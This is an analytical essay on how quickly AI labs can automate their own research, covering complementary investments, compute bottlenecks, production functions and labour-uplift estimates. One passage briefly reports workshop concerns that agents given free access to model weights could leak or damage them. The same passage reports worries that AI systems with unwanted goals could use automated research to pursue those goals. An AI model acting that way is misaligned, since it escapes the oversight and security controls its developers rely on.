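Factory owners relied on engineers, toolmakers and utilities for much of what they needed to get the full benefit of electric motors. People who expect little delay at AI labs accept that labs need complementary investments too, but argue that a lab can make nearly all of them itself, and quickly, because nearly all are software.

### Old buildings and old code

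Many factory owners put off giving each machine its own electric motor because their steam plants were still worth running. AI research has no equivalent of those plants. Researchers worked on computers before agents arrived, so an agent can read the same files, type the same commands and use the same chips as the people it helps. If a lab wants a new system for launching experiments, it can build one while the old one keeps running and move its teams over one at a time.

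Large labs can have old codebases that are as hard to change as old factory machinery; Google DeepMind, for example, belongs to a company founded in 1998. But agents are good at reading code they haven't seen before. Some of the best early evidence comes from *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a closed workshop that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. The report quotes Anthropic's account of how new data scientists on one of its teams give the whole codebase to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic says the agent finds the relevant documentation and explains which data sources supply which dashboards, so the newcomers no longer need a separate catalogue. It also reported that its security engineers could resolve some problems three times as fast this way.

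Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had a reason to make the tool look good. Toner and colleagues say they confirmed in private conversations with people at the labs that staff widely used such tools, but considered the size of the gains unclear.

Chains of approval are a different kind of obstacle, because an agent can't remove a sign-off it needs. Managers can, and changing a rule is much cheaper than changing a building. But they will probably want to keep some rules, such as those that stop an untested change from ruining an expensive training run.

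### Know-how

In an AI lab, the people who use the technology also build it, and Toner and colleagues think this gives them two advantages. First, researchers at frontier companies know their models' strengths and weaknesses, so they can choose and divide up jobs to suit them. In 1900, by contrast, only a few engineers could design an electric factory, and they had learned to do it one site at a time. Second, the researchers know AI research best, so they tend to develop and test new models with its tasks in mind. A mill owner more or less had to take the motors that manufacturers sold, whereas a lab that finds its model bad at some research task can train the next version to do it better.

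One successful researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks, models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Choosing the tasks is a skill, and lab staff can start learning it early because they often use new models in their research before their public release. What they learn also spreads easily, because once one team has written good instructions for its agents, every other team can copy them the same day.

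Labs can also test new ways of organizing work much faster than factories could. A fair test of group drive against unit drive required a whole plant, whereas a lab can try two ways of organizing its agents on dozens of small experiments in a week. Training a frontier model is the exception, because it is so expensive and rare that a lab gets few chances to learn how agents perform in it. But researchers do most of their work on much smaller models, and a lab can reorganize that work first. Better routines wouldn't end the lack of practice at full scale, because it comes from the price of computing power.

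### Unwritten knowledge and old habits

Much of what good researchers know isn't written down, so agents can't read it. The AI researcher Daniel Paleka takes this objection seriously in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* (2025). Big research projects contain plenty of what he calls "dark matter", work that fits no recognized category. He thinks the central difficulty is taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth trying. Nobody quite knows how to train a model to have taste, because evidence about an idea is sparse and arrives long after someone proposes it.

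He replies that a lab can speed up its researchers without automating their taste. It can train agents to turn instructions into code, work out what a researcher meant, run experiments and fix small faults, look for bugs, notice oddities in the data and flag runs that go wrong. These jobs take up a significant part of a researcher's time, and the lab can produce many automatically scored examples of each. Alternatively, since people do this work by typing, the lab can record its own staff and train a model to imitate them, whereas a factory manager could time a skilled machinist but had no way to copy the skill into a machine.

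Amdahl's law implies that the work agents leave to people still limits the speed-up. Paleka's argument implies a higher limit but doesn't eliminate it, and the labs' own data suggest that plenty of work remains difficult for agents. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that AI can complete inside OpenAI and Google with the length that METR's benchmark would suggest for equally capable models. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

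Missing tools may explain part of the gap, and a lab can add them. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from the benchmark predicted. If labs could easily train models to fit their own work, that figure should be catching up.

Researchers' habits may be a smaller problem than workers' habits were in electrification and computing, because a lab has a few thousand people who need to work differently, rather than millions. Researchers also chose to work on AI, and most of them presumably want it to succeed. But the workers at MacroMed were willing too, and their old rule about never stopping a machine still undermined the benefits of the new equipment. Similarly, a researcher who trained when each experiment took a week to code may keep running a few cautious experiments when agents could run fifty.

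An agent that learned research by imitating the staff could pick up their caution along with their skill, so it might not be as free of old habits as the inexperienced employees at MacroMed's new site. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and receives a score, is less likely to copy old habits, but the lab must be able to trust the score. Paleka expects reinforcement learning to produce ways of working that no person has used.

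### Agents that build their own tools

Agents can write much of what other agents need, including tests, documentation and isolated systems where code can run safely. Electric motors, by contrast, could not help design factories, and manufacturers had to wait for toolmakers to adapt their machines. An employee of a frontier company told the CSET workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made by himself. These are simulated tasks for a model to practise on, and the company's future models would train on them.

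If the new technology builds some of the intangible capital, fewer workers have to stop their usual work to build it, which weakens the J-curve.

In the earlier example, 20 of a lab's 100 researchers built tools for two quarters, and the lab then took about ten weeks to make up the lost research. If agents let the same 20 people finish in a third of the time, the lab makes up its loss in three and a half weeks. The change matters most in the case that looked worst for labs, where a new model arrives every two quarters, the old tools become useless and the lab immediately stops using its old model. Average output in that case rises from 80 to 127, where 100 is the output before the lab had agents. The factor of three is an assumption, but toolbuilding should take less work as the agents improve.

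Agents can't so easily show that their own work can be trusted. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both, and automated review only partly solves this.

AI agents also need the lab's permission to act. Labs guard their training methods and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and an agent with free access to either could leak or damage them. Several people at the workshop worried that AI systems with unwanted goals might use automated research to pursue those goals.

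A lab can avoid some of these restrictions by giving agents sealed-off systems to work in. Toner and colleagues also expect competition to push labs to automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike the consequences. Still, security is a more serious objection than old code, because the case for restricting agents gets stronger as they become more capable. This source of delay could therefore grow, whereas factories had less reason each year to keep their line shafts.

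### Why a lab can speed itself up

Paleka's *Four views of AI automation* (2025) combines several of these advantages into one argument. He considers automation at four levels: the model, the researcher, the lab and the economy. A model's skill at research doesn't lead directly to a better successor, which also depends on many other things. A researcher who works faster mostly improves models in general and rarely speeds up their own future work. Growth in the wider economy pays for more chips, but much of the economy has little to do with AI research, and slow-moving institutions govern it.

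He argues that the lab has the most power over its own acceleration. It can identify its bottlenecks and train models to relieve them. It is big enough to have people plan carefully how to use its resources, and its leaders can decide to move them. Any gain in productivity helps the lab make the next one.

This argument is about motive and control, and Paleka doesn't estimate how large the gains are. He also lists a lab's other tasks, such as raising money and serving customers, which compete with research for people and chips. But the argument is a good reason not to treat labs as typical firms. When a textile mill electrified well, its cloth became cheaper, but this didn't help improve the next electric motor.

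### Steady progress in labs, sudden change elsewhere

Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the period when AI goes from doing a modest share of human work to surpassing people at nearly all of it. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), Paleka argues that early adoption will make this period look slow from inside AI research. Labs constantly work on automating their own jobs, so they use each improvement soon after it becomes possible. They pay less attention to other jobs unless automating them brings in money. He expects that for a year or two, public models will do much worse than they could at tasks unrelated to AI research. When labs turn to those tasks, a teacher or novelist would see years of improvement at once.

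"Slow" here means steady, and doesn't imply that labs will wait long for results. Paleka isn't sure that progress will stay smooth, and he thinks a lot depends on limits outside research.

His argument conflicts with the J-curve. If labs adopt each improvement as it comes, they never accumulate unused capability for a later reorganization to release. Disappointing progress at a lab would then point to a bottleneck, and a surge would be unlikely once staff had adjusted. The weak point is his assumption that strong incentives leave few easy gains unclaimed. Factory owners also wanted to cut costs, yet most took decades to find the better layout. Labs' faster trials and greater control over their tools are better reasons for optimism than their incentives.

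Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found a similar pattern in 2023. He published *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* alongside a model of how AI might automate both research and the wider economy. The table gives his rough probabilities for how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of tasks to 100 percent, assuming it reaches human level by 2100.

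| Time from 20% to 100% | Cognitive tasks across the economy | Tasks in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

Automation takes longer in AI research than in the wider economy because it starts earlier. Davidson expected that by the time AI could do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would already be doing more than 20 percent of AI research and speeding up later progress.

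The claim that change will be fast outside labs is more doubtful. Toner and colleagues point out that AI may need large amounts of data from each field to be useful there, and labs have far more data about their own work than about anyone else's. A lab could therefore automate its research completely while other fields lag behind. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, similarly argues that the evidence from Anthropic concerns the automation of AI research and can't show that progress will carry over to other fields.

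### What the CSET workshop disagreed about

Most people at the workshop expected labs to use AI for more and more of their research. Of those with strong views on where this would lead, most expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or a plateau much earlier. Toner and colleagues describe four different pictures of how automation works, and found that participants kept talking past each other because they held different ones.

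In the first of four scenarios, AI speeds up research by perhaps 20 percent, then 10 times, then 100 and 1,000 times, overcoming bottlenecks along the way. The second begins the same way, but the acceleration fades because each further advance in capability requires more computing power and other inputs than the lab can provide. The third follows Amdahl's law. Agents take over coding and running experiments, but the work left to humans, such as devising new research programmes, limits the overall speedup. In the fourth, the "expanding pie", progress may be very fast but keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, much as Narayanan expects.

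None of these accounts includes a long delay while the lab reorganizes. The sceptics at the workshop seem to have been thinking mainly about input bottlenecks, and the main lag the report discusses is outside the labs. This is weak evidence that people close to the labs don't see this adjustment as the main obstacle. But they may have overlooked it, since researchers tend to think more about models than about management.

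The workshop did discuss one obstacle that could be either a lag or a bottleneck. In 2025, frontier models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. An optimist could blame the software connecting the models to the computer and expect rapid improvement once someone fixed it, while a pessimist could see a sign of limited intelligence. Toner and colleagues concluded that new evidence might not settle such disputes in advance, because each side can explain why an unwelcome result is temporary. They suggested watching whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that are hard to automate, which would support the expanding pie.

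### How much delay forecasters assume

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* deals with the delay partly through its definition of when AI can "readily" perform a task. The necessary engineering and workflow changes must be profitable and take no more than a year for an organization that makes them a priority. This limits how much preparation a task may need, but the model doesn't add a year's delay before AI starts work. Davidson also adjusted his probabilities by hand to allow for the friction in deploying AI that his simulations left out.

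He argued that restructuring a business for partial automation typically takes decades, and he expected AI to take about ten years to go from doing 20 percent of the economy's tasks to doing over 95 percent, even though its capabilities might cover the same range in three. But he expected AI's impact on AI research to follow its capabilities "fairly closely", because the field has plenty of code to train on and involves little physical work, and researchers who automate their own jobs face little regulation and don't have to market anything. He still listed deployment lags among the reasons progress might be slower than he thought.

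The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, relies on similar reasoning. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, argues in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten) that a takeoff of about a year is possible because it happens inside a data centre, where factory construction and regulation can't delay it.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, replaced the scenario's models with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The post introducing the new model discusses limits on computing power, labour and data, but doesn't mention a separate delay for adoption inside a lab. One of the model's milestones is an "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff. To qualify, the AI would have to be as productive, if dropped into the present day, as the human coders would be without any AI. The definition allows no time for preparation, although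 the one for an AI that could automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States allows three months.

Such a definition still accounts for the delay, because it makes the difficulty of fitting AI into a lab part of the capability that the AI must reach. A model that needed half a year of new tools before it could replace the coders wouldn't yet be an Automated Coder. But the forecasters then have to guess how capable an AI must be to meet the definition. They originally did this by choosing a task length on METR's benchmark, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that it was unclear which length would be enough.

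Two other models also leave the delay out or place it elsewhere. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has a parameter called automation velocity, *v*. For automation to rise from 50 to 73 percent of research tasks, AI software must improve by a factor of *e*^(1/*v*), which is 2.7 when *v* = 1 and 7.4 when *v* = 0.5. Difficulty in adopting AI could justify a lower *v*, but automation would still rise only as capability improves, not with time alone. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* describes a model of AI and the economy that does include adjustment costs, but they apply to building computing infrastructure quickly.

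In their August update, Lifland and colleagues added a delay to the AI Futures Model. A better algorithm now has an effect only after the lab has trained a model with it, which makes a very fast takeoff less likely. They also clarified that their forecasts assume labs go as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes any deliberate slowdown, including one caused by security rules.

They also added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2 and thought that an Automated Coder would correspond to about 20. He estimated that the gain, meaning the uplift minus 1, doubled every five months. Going from a gain of 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

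This method already includes some adoption delay, because it starts from what engineers achieve with their current tools and habits. A constant lag therefore wouldn't change the date. If the lag grew by six months, the date would move to November 2028. That shift is small compared with the spread among the three forecasters, whose full forecasts gave median dates for an Automated Coder ranging from November 2027 to January 2030.

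By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had moved their forecasts earlier. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* predicted that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, which they took to imply that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given such a speedup less than a 4 percent chance by then. If the model had wrongly ignored a long adoption delay, it should have predicted the speedup too early. It instead predicted the speedup too late, if METR's estimate is right, although other errors could have hidden the effect of a missing delay.

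## The view that computing power for experiments sets the pace

Some people think that the pace of AI progress depends mainly on experiment compute, the computing power a lab uses to test research ideas. A lab has to train models on chips to find out which of its ideas work. This is true even if it has finished all of its complementary investments, so that its agents have good tools, its staff have given up their old habits, and its approval rules suit the new way of working. If this view is right, how quickly labs reorganize matters much less.

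Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* takes this position. It quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that the programme would go about five times faster with ten times the compute. The research organization Forethought asked AI researchers to imagine a lab with abundant AI labour. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports that most of them named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and that one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. Agents that write code faster would make such a backlog longer.

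### Two production functions

A production function is a formula for how much output a firm gets from each combination of inputs. Here the inputs are research labour, *L*, which counts any help from AI, and experiment compute, *C*. The output is the rate at which the lab improves its algorithms. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, uses this one:

progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

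Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. The exponents add up to 1, so a lab that doubles both inputs doubles its progress. If compute stays fixed, 10 times the labour gives about 3.5 times the progress. Every further doubling of labour raises progress by another 46 percent, without limit.

In another common form, one input is a poor substitute for the other:

progress = 1 / (0.5/*L* + 0.5/*C*)

If labour and computing power both start at 1 and only labour grows, 10 times the labour gives only 1.8 times the progress, and even unlimited labour can't more than double it. Amdahl's law gives the same figures when agents speed up half of the work.

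The two formulas differ in their elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is the percentage by which a firm that minimizes its costs changes the ratio of its inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. The elasticity is 1 in Greenblatt's formula and 0.5 in the other. At 0, the lab needs the two inputs in fixed proportions. If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed supply of chips caps progress.

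The table shows how many times faster algorithms improve under each formula.

| Research labour | Cobb-Douglas, compute fixed | Elasticity 0.5, compute fixed | Cobb-Douglas, compute doubled | Elasticity 0.5, compute doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 times | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| 100 times | 12.6 | 2.0 | 17.2 | 3.9 |

The formulas give almost the same answer when labour doubles, but their answers differ by a factor of six when labour increases 100-fold. A lab that has had only modest help from AI therefore can't easily tell which formula fits its own research.

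The exponents are also uncertain. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt calls his numbers a guess and considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The Gemini researcher's guess that 10 times the compute would bring five times the progress fits the pessimistic end of that range. It implies a compute exponent of 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for labour, so 10 times the labour would only double progress. But the guess was about the whole Gemini programme, which would also use extra chips to train bigger models, so it probably overstates the value of experiments alone.

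### Wages and chips at four labs

The only direct attempt to estimate the elasticity from the labs' own behaviour seems to be by Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Over that period, researchers became much more expensive relative to computation. If chips can easily replace people, labs should have responded by using far more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated this equation:

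ln(research compute / employees) = constant + *σ* × ln(wage / price of compute)

Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. The estimated value of 2.58 means that the two replace each other easily, so a shortage of chips need not hold back a lab with plenty of AI labour.

They then changed the second input to the number of experiments a lab could run near the size of its largest models, which is research compute divided by training compute. Models have grown so much that an experiment close to full size in 2018 would be tiny today. With this input, the estimate of *σ* fell to −0.10. Their model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour adds nothing unless the lab can also run more of these large experiments. The result reversed because computation had become cheaper relative to wages,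 while a near-frontier experiment had become more expensive.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute the labs spent on research, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every lab in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90 percent of research and development compute and final training runs took 10 percent. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research. An error of the same factor every year wouldn't affect *σ*, but an error that changed over time would. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their assumption amounts to holding the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which could badly distort the second estimate.

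The first estimate is fragile too. It drops to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of compute. The paper describes these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of 1, the threshold that determines whether compute is a bottleneck.

Better data would help, and labs have begun to release some. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Until labs release much more, the study is mainly useful for showing that the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

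### Smaller experiments and better choices

A lab with many capable agents could try to learn more from each chip by having them design experiments more carefully, stop hopeless runs early, and get more out of tests on small models. Whitfill and Wu point out that if a lab can predict full-size results from experiments a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many.

But a saving of this kind speeds the lab up only once. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the sceptic's reply that ideas keep getting harder to find, so even a lab with perfectly efficient experiments needs more and more of them to keep up its pace. To keep accelerating with the same chips, it would have to keep finding new savings. The article still concludes that there is a good chance compute won't slow a software intelligence explosion (a self-sustaining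 acceleration that needs no extra chips) until its late stages.

Small experiments can also mislead, because some improvements save more computation as models grow. Epoch AI puts the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in this group. A lab that tested only on small models might discard such an idea. Other improvements work at any size. Epoch AI's example is layer normalization, a step that keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range. It sped up the much smaller networks of 2016, and developers still often use it.

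It is unclear how many future ideas will be like the transformer. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past progress in algorithms has helped large models much more than small ones, which seems bad for a lab short of chips. But they suggest that researchers may have looked for ideas that suited large models because labs expected to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for different ideas.

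In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, say they think an intelligence explosion driven by software is possible. But the limited data suggest to them that it isn't possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They say nobody knows whether experiments must grow that way. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and they might get better at it with more work.

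Choosing better experiments requires good judgement, and so far there is little evidence that agents have it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. This was an early result about a single technique, but a lab that let agents like these choose its experiments would waste computing power.

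### How much faster researchers must work to double AI progress

The production function also works in reverse. A measured speedup in AI progress gives a rough estimate of how much faster the researchers must be working.

Greenblatt defines "faster" in terms of serial labour acceleration, or labour uplift. A company could in theory either keep its AI tools, or give them up and have every employee do everything *X* times faster, including thinking, meetings and writing. The uplift is the value of *X* at which the company would value the two options equally. He distinguishes this from hiring *X* times as many people with the same skills, which is worth much less. It also differs from how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, since people use AI for low-value tasks that they would otherwise have skipped.

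These distinctions matter because Anthropic did not make clear what it meant when it reported in early 2026 that its staff estimated a productivity gain of about 4 times from the model Claude Mythos Preview. Greenblatt guessed that the labour uplift was about 1.55 times.

In November 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, did the reverse calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She started from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which she did not work on. It found that capabilities had been improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. She then reasons in three steps.

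Cotra first separates algorithms from training compute. Capabilities depend on the amount of computation in the final training run and on compute multipliers, which are improvements in algorithms that give the same capability for less training computation. Faster researchers improve only the multipliers, so the multipliers have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra estimates that they have to improve 2.5 times as fast if algorithms normally account for two-thirds of progress (2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2), and 3 times as fast if algorithms account for half. She widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

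Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, so both exponents are 0.5. To make the multipliers improve *m* times as fast with no extra compute, labour has to rise by a factor of *m* squared, which gives an uplift of 4 to 9.

Finally, Cotra corrects for ideas getting harder to find. A lab that moves faster uses up its easy ideas sooner, and hiring doesn't speed up to compensate. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. She thinks the lab may need an uplift of about 10 after several months of faster progress, though she calls this very uncertain.

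The accounting in the first step is fairly reliable, but the share of progress due to algorithms is an estimate. The form of the function and its equal exponents are assumptions, and the results depend heavily on them. The table shows the labour uplift that would double overall progress, before any correction for ideas becoming harder to find.

| Normal share of progress due to algorithms | Labour exponent 0.7 | Labour exponent 0.55 | Labour exponent 0.5 | Labour exponent 0.3 |
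|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 3.7 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 21 |
| Half | 4.8 | 7.4 | 9.0 | 39 |

Greenblatt's preferred numbers give a required uplift of 5.3, and he understands the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8. Anthropic said it would need an uplift about ten times what it had observed, or roughly 40 if the observed figure was 4. Greenblatt was very sceptical of this and asked the company to explain its modelling. A figure that high would follow if, for example, algorithms accounted for only half of progress and compute mattered much more than labour (bottom right of the table).

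If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, no uplift is large enough. The multipliers would have to improve at least 2.5 times as fast, but with equal weights they can improve at most twice as fast. A doubling that came from labour alone would therefore be strong evidence against that form.

The correction for ideas getting harder to find could also be much larger than Cotra's. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and that research effort must also triple each year to sustain this. If a lab's algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast as normal for three months, they end up about 1.5 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, so the lab needs 1.5 times as much research effort to maintain the new pace. If labour has an exponent of 0.5 and must supply all of the increase, the required uplift rises from 6.3 to about 14 after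 three months and more than 30 after six.

These figures assume that a 1 percent increase in research effort makes algorithms 1 percent more efficient in the long run. Chan and colleagues cite more optimistic estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 percent. At 1.5 percent, the required uplift falls to about 11 after three months and 19 after six. Cotra's figure of 10 is therefore plausible if the full speed-up was recent, but probably too low if it had lasted for most of the year.

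She notes that Anthropic's staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12 from internal models, surprisingly close to her result. These reports are weak support, since the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. A figure of 12 is also hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026. Either the uplift rose more than sixfold in about half a year, or at least one of the figures is badly wrong.

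### When faster research pays for itself

So far, labour uplift has been a fixed number, but better algorithms produce better models, which then help to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, ask when this loop would keep accelerating without any extra chips or staff. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

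The return to research is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1 percent more research effort, and they set it at about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and put the effect of algorithms on that score at about 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

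To estimate how close Anthropic was to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues spread the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported over the 16 points by which Claude Opus 4.8 beat a model from February 2025. The result is 9 percent a point, which is below the threshold even though they think the reported gain is very likely too high. The calculation also treats labour as the whole of research effort. With Greenblatt's exponents, the same gain would raise effort by only about 5 percent a point. But this is an average over a period that began when agents barely helped, and they expect the effect of each point to grow.

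Experiment compute affects the middle number. If AI labour keeps growing while the supply of chips stays fixed, and AI labour is a poor substitute for chips, each further point of capability adds less to research effort. A lab could then pass the threshold for a while and fall back below it, producing a burst of progress instead of a lasting acceleration. In a note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, say they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. They also call their calibration "very loose".

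In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gets a self-sustaining acceleration in 49 percent of his simulations. But he deliberately counts only the chips that run AI researchers, not the ones that run experiments. So the 49 percent is best read as the chance of such an acceleration if compute for experiments never runs short.

AI agents and experiments compete for the same chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Inference Magazine had argued that a lab should run no AI researchers unless their ideas were better than those of its best people, because each one would take chips away from experiments. That seems too strong, since agents also write code and catch faults that would otherwise ruin an experiment.

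Running agents leaves less compute for experiments, though. If agents did all the research labour and running more of them were as good as making researchers faster, Greenblatt's exponents imply that a lab should use 55 percent of its research compute for agents and 45 percent for experiments. The lab would progress about 30 percent more slowly than if the same labour took no compute, because it would run fewer experiments.

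### Whether chips are a complementary investment

A lab must spend money on chips to get the full benefit of its agents, so chips are a complementary investment in a broad sense. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a lab whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to increase its research compute in proportion. If it raises both labour and compute tenfold, progress rises tenfold under either production function. The slowdown would then be an adjustment lag, lasting until the new chips were running.

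A lab can copy better routines at almost no cost, but it needs more chips each time it wants to run more experiments. Labs were already adding chips quickly before agents became useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year. This growth helped produce the earlier rate of progress, so a lab that keeps adding chips at the same rate won't progress any faster because of them.

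Suppose a lab's research compute used to triple each year and now quadruples, while its labour uplift is 10. After a year, the lab has a third more compute than it would have had on its old path. With an elasticity of 0.5, its speed-up rises from 1.8 to 2.4 times after one year and 3.0 after two. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the speed-up rises from 3.5 to 4.0 and then 4.6. Extra compute helps more when labour is a poor substitute for it, but relieving the shortage takes years of unusually fast growth.

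A single lab can probably manage this for a while. Josh You writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. A lab can also move chips from serving customers to research, or outbid other buyers. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

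The labs together can't grow this way for long. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in the past year. If the total kept growing at that rate, a lab that started with a tenth of the world's capacity and quadrupled its own every year would need all of it in a little over five years. Faster growth requires more chip factories, data centres and power supplies. Chan and colleagues note that manufacturing and construction cycles take years, and local opposition can stop a project. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count by *The Economist* of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

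The length of the slowdown therefore depends on where the extra chips come from. If a lab can divert chips from serving its customers or buy them from other users, the delay may last only months. If it has to wait for new data centres, the delay is probably a few years, much as small factories waited for utilities to build their networks. And if the computing power needed for near-frontier experiments grows as fast as the supply of chips, the shortage never ends, and chips are a true input bottleneck.

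Labs would still spend some time waiting even if they had plenty of chips. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. A lab can partly avoid this delay by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, or by finding more efficient ways to train, but nobody yet knows how much either approach can help.

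## Checking results and choosing what to test

A lab with all the chips it wants would still have to decide which experiments to run and whether to believe the results. People who expect a long delay think humans will keep doing both jobs at human speed while agents speed up everything else. People who expect little delay think labs can build tools to do most of the checking, and models will soon choose experiments well enough.

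### Code review at Anthropic

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that human code review had become a bottleneck at the company. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, while engineers direct it and review the results. Staff who worked with the company's best models were also coming up with far more ideas for projects, tools and simulations than Anthropic could pursue.

Anthropic responded to the first problem by automating part of the review. A version of Claude now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they join the shared codebase. The company looked back at past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that if the automated reviewer had read every change, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind those incidents before they reached users.

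All of these bugs had got past Anthropic's checks at the time, so the tool can find serious mistakes that very good engineers miss. If it stops a third of the bugs that would otherwise escape, Anthropic can merge 1.5 times as much code with the same number of incidents. That is a useful gain, but the company's code output had grown by much more.

The test doesn't show that the tool could replace human reviewers. It covers only bugs that people missed, and the tool might miss many that people catch easily. Anthropic gave no figure for false alarms. If the tool flagged ten harmless changes for every real bug, engineers would have to look at all of them. The company's engineers wrote the code in the test, but Claude writes most of the new code, and a reviewer built on the same model may miss the mistakes Claude makes.

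A bigger limitation for research is that incidents on claude.ai include only faults that somebody noticed. A bug in an experiment may make a good idea look bad without crashing anything, and researchers have little reason to investigate an idea that seems to have failed.

### What a surplus of ideas is worth

Good judgement is more valuable when a lab has more ideas than it can test. Suppose 5 percent of its ideas are good and it has enough chips to test 100 ideas. The table shows how many good ideas the lab would find with three levels of judgement. The middle row assumes a rough screen that passes 80 percent of good ideas and 20 percent of bad ones.

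| How the lab chooses what to test | Good ideas found out of 200 | Good ideas found out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5 | 5 |
| Rough screening | 9 | 17 |
| Perfect judgement | 10 | 100 |

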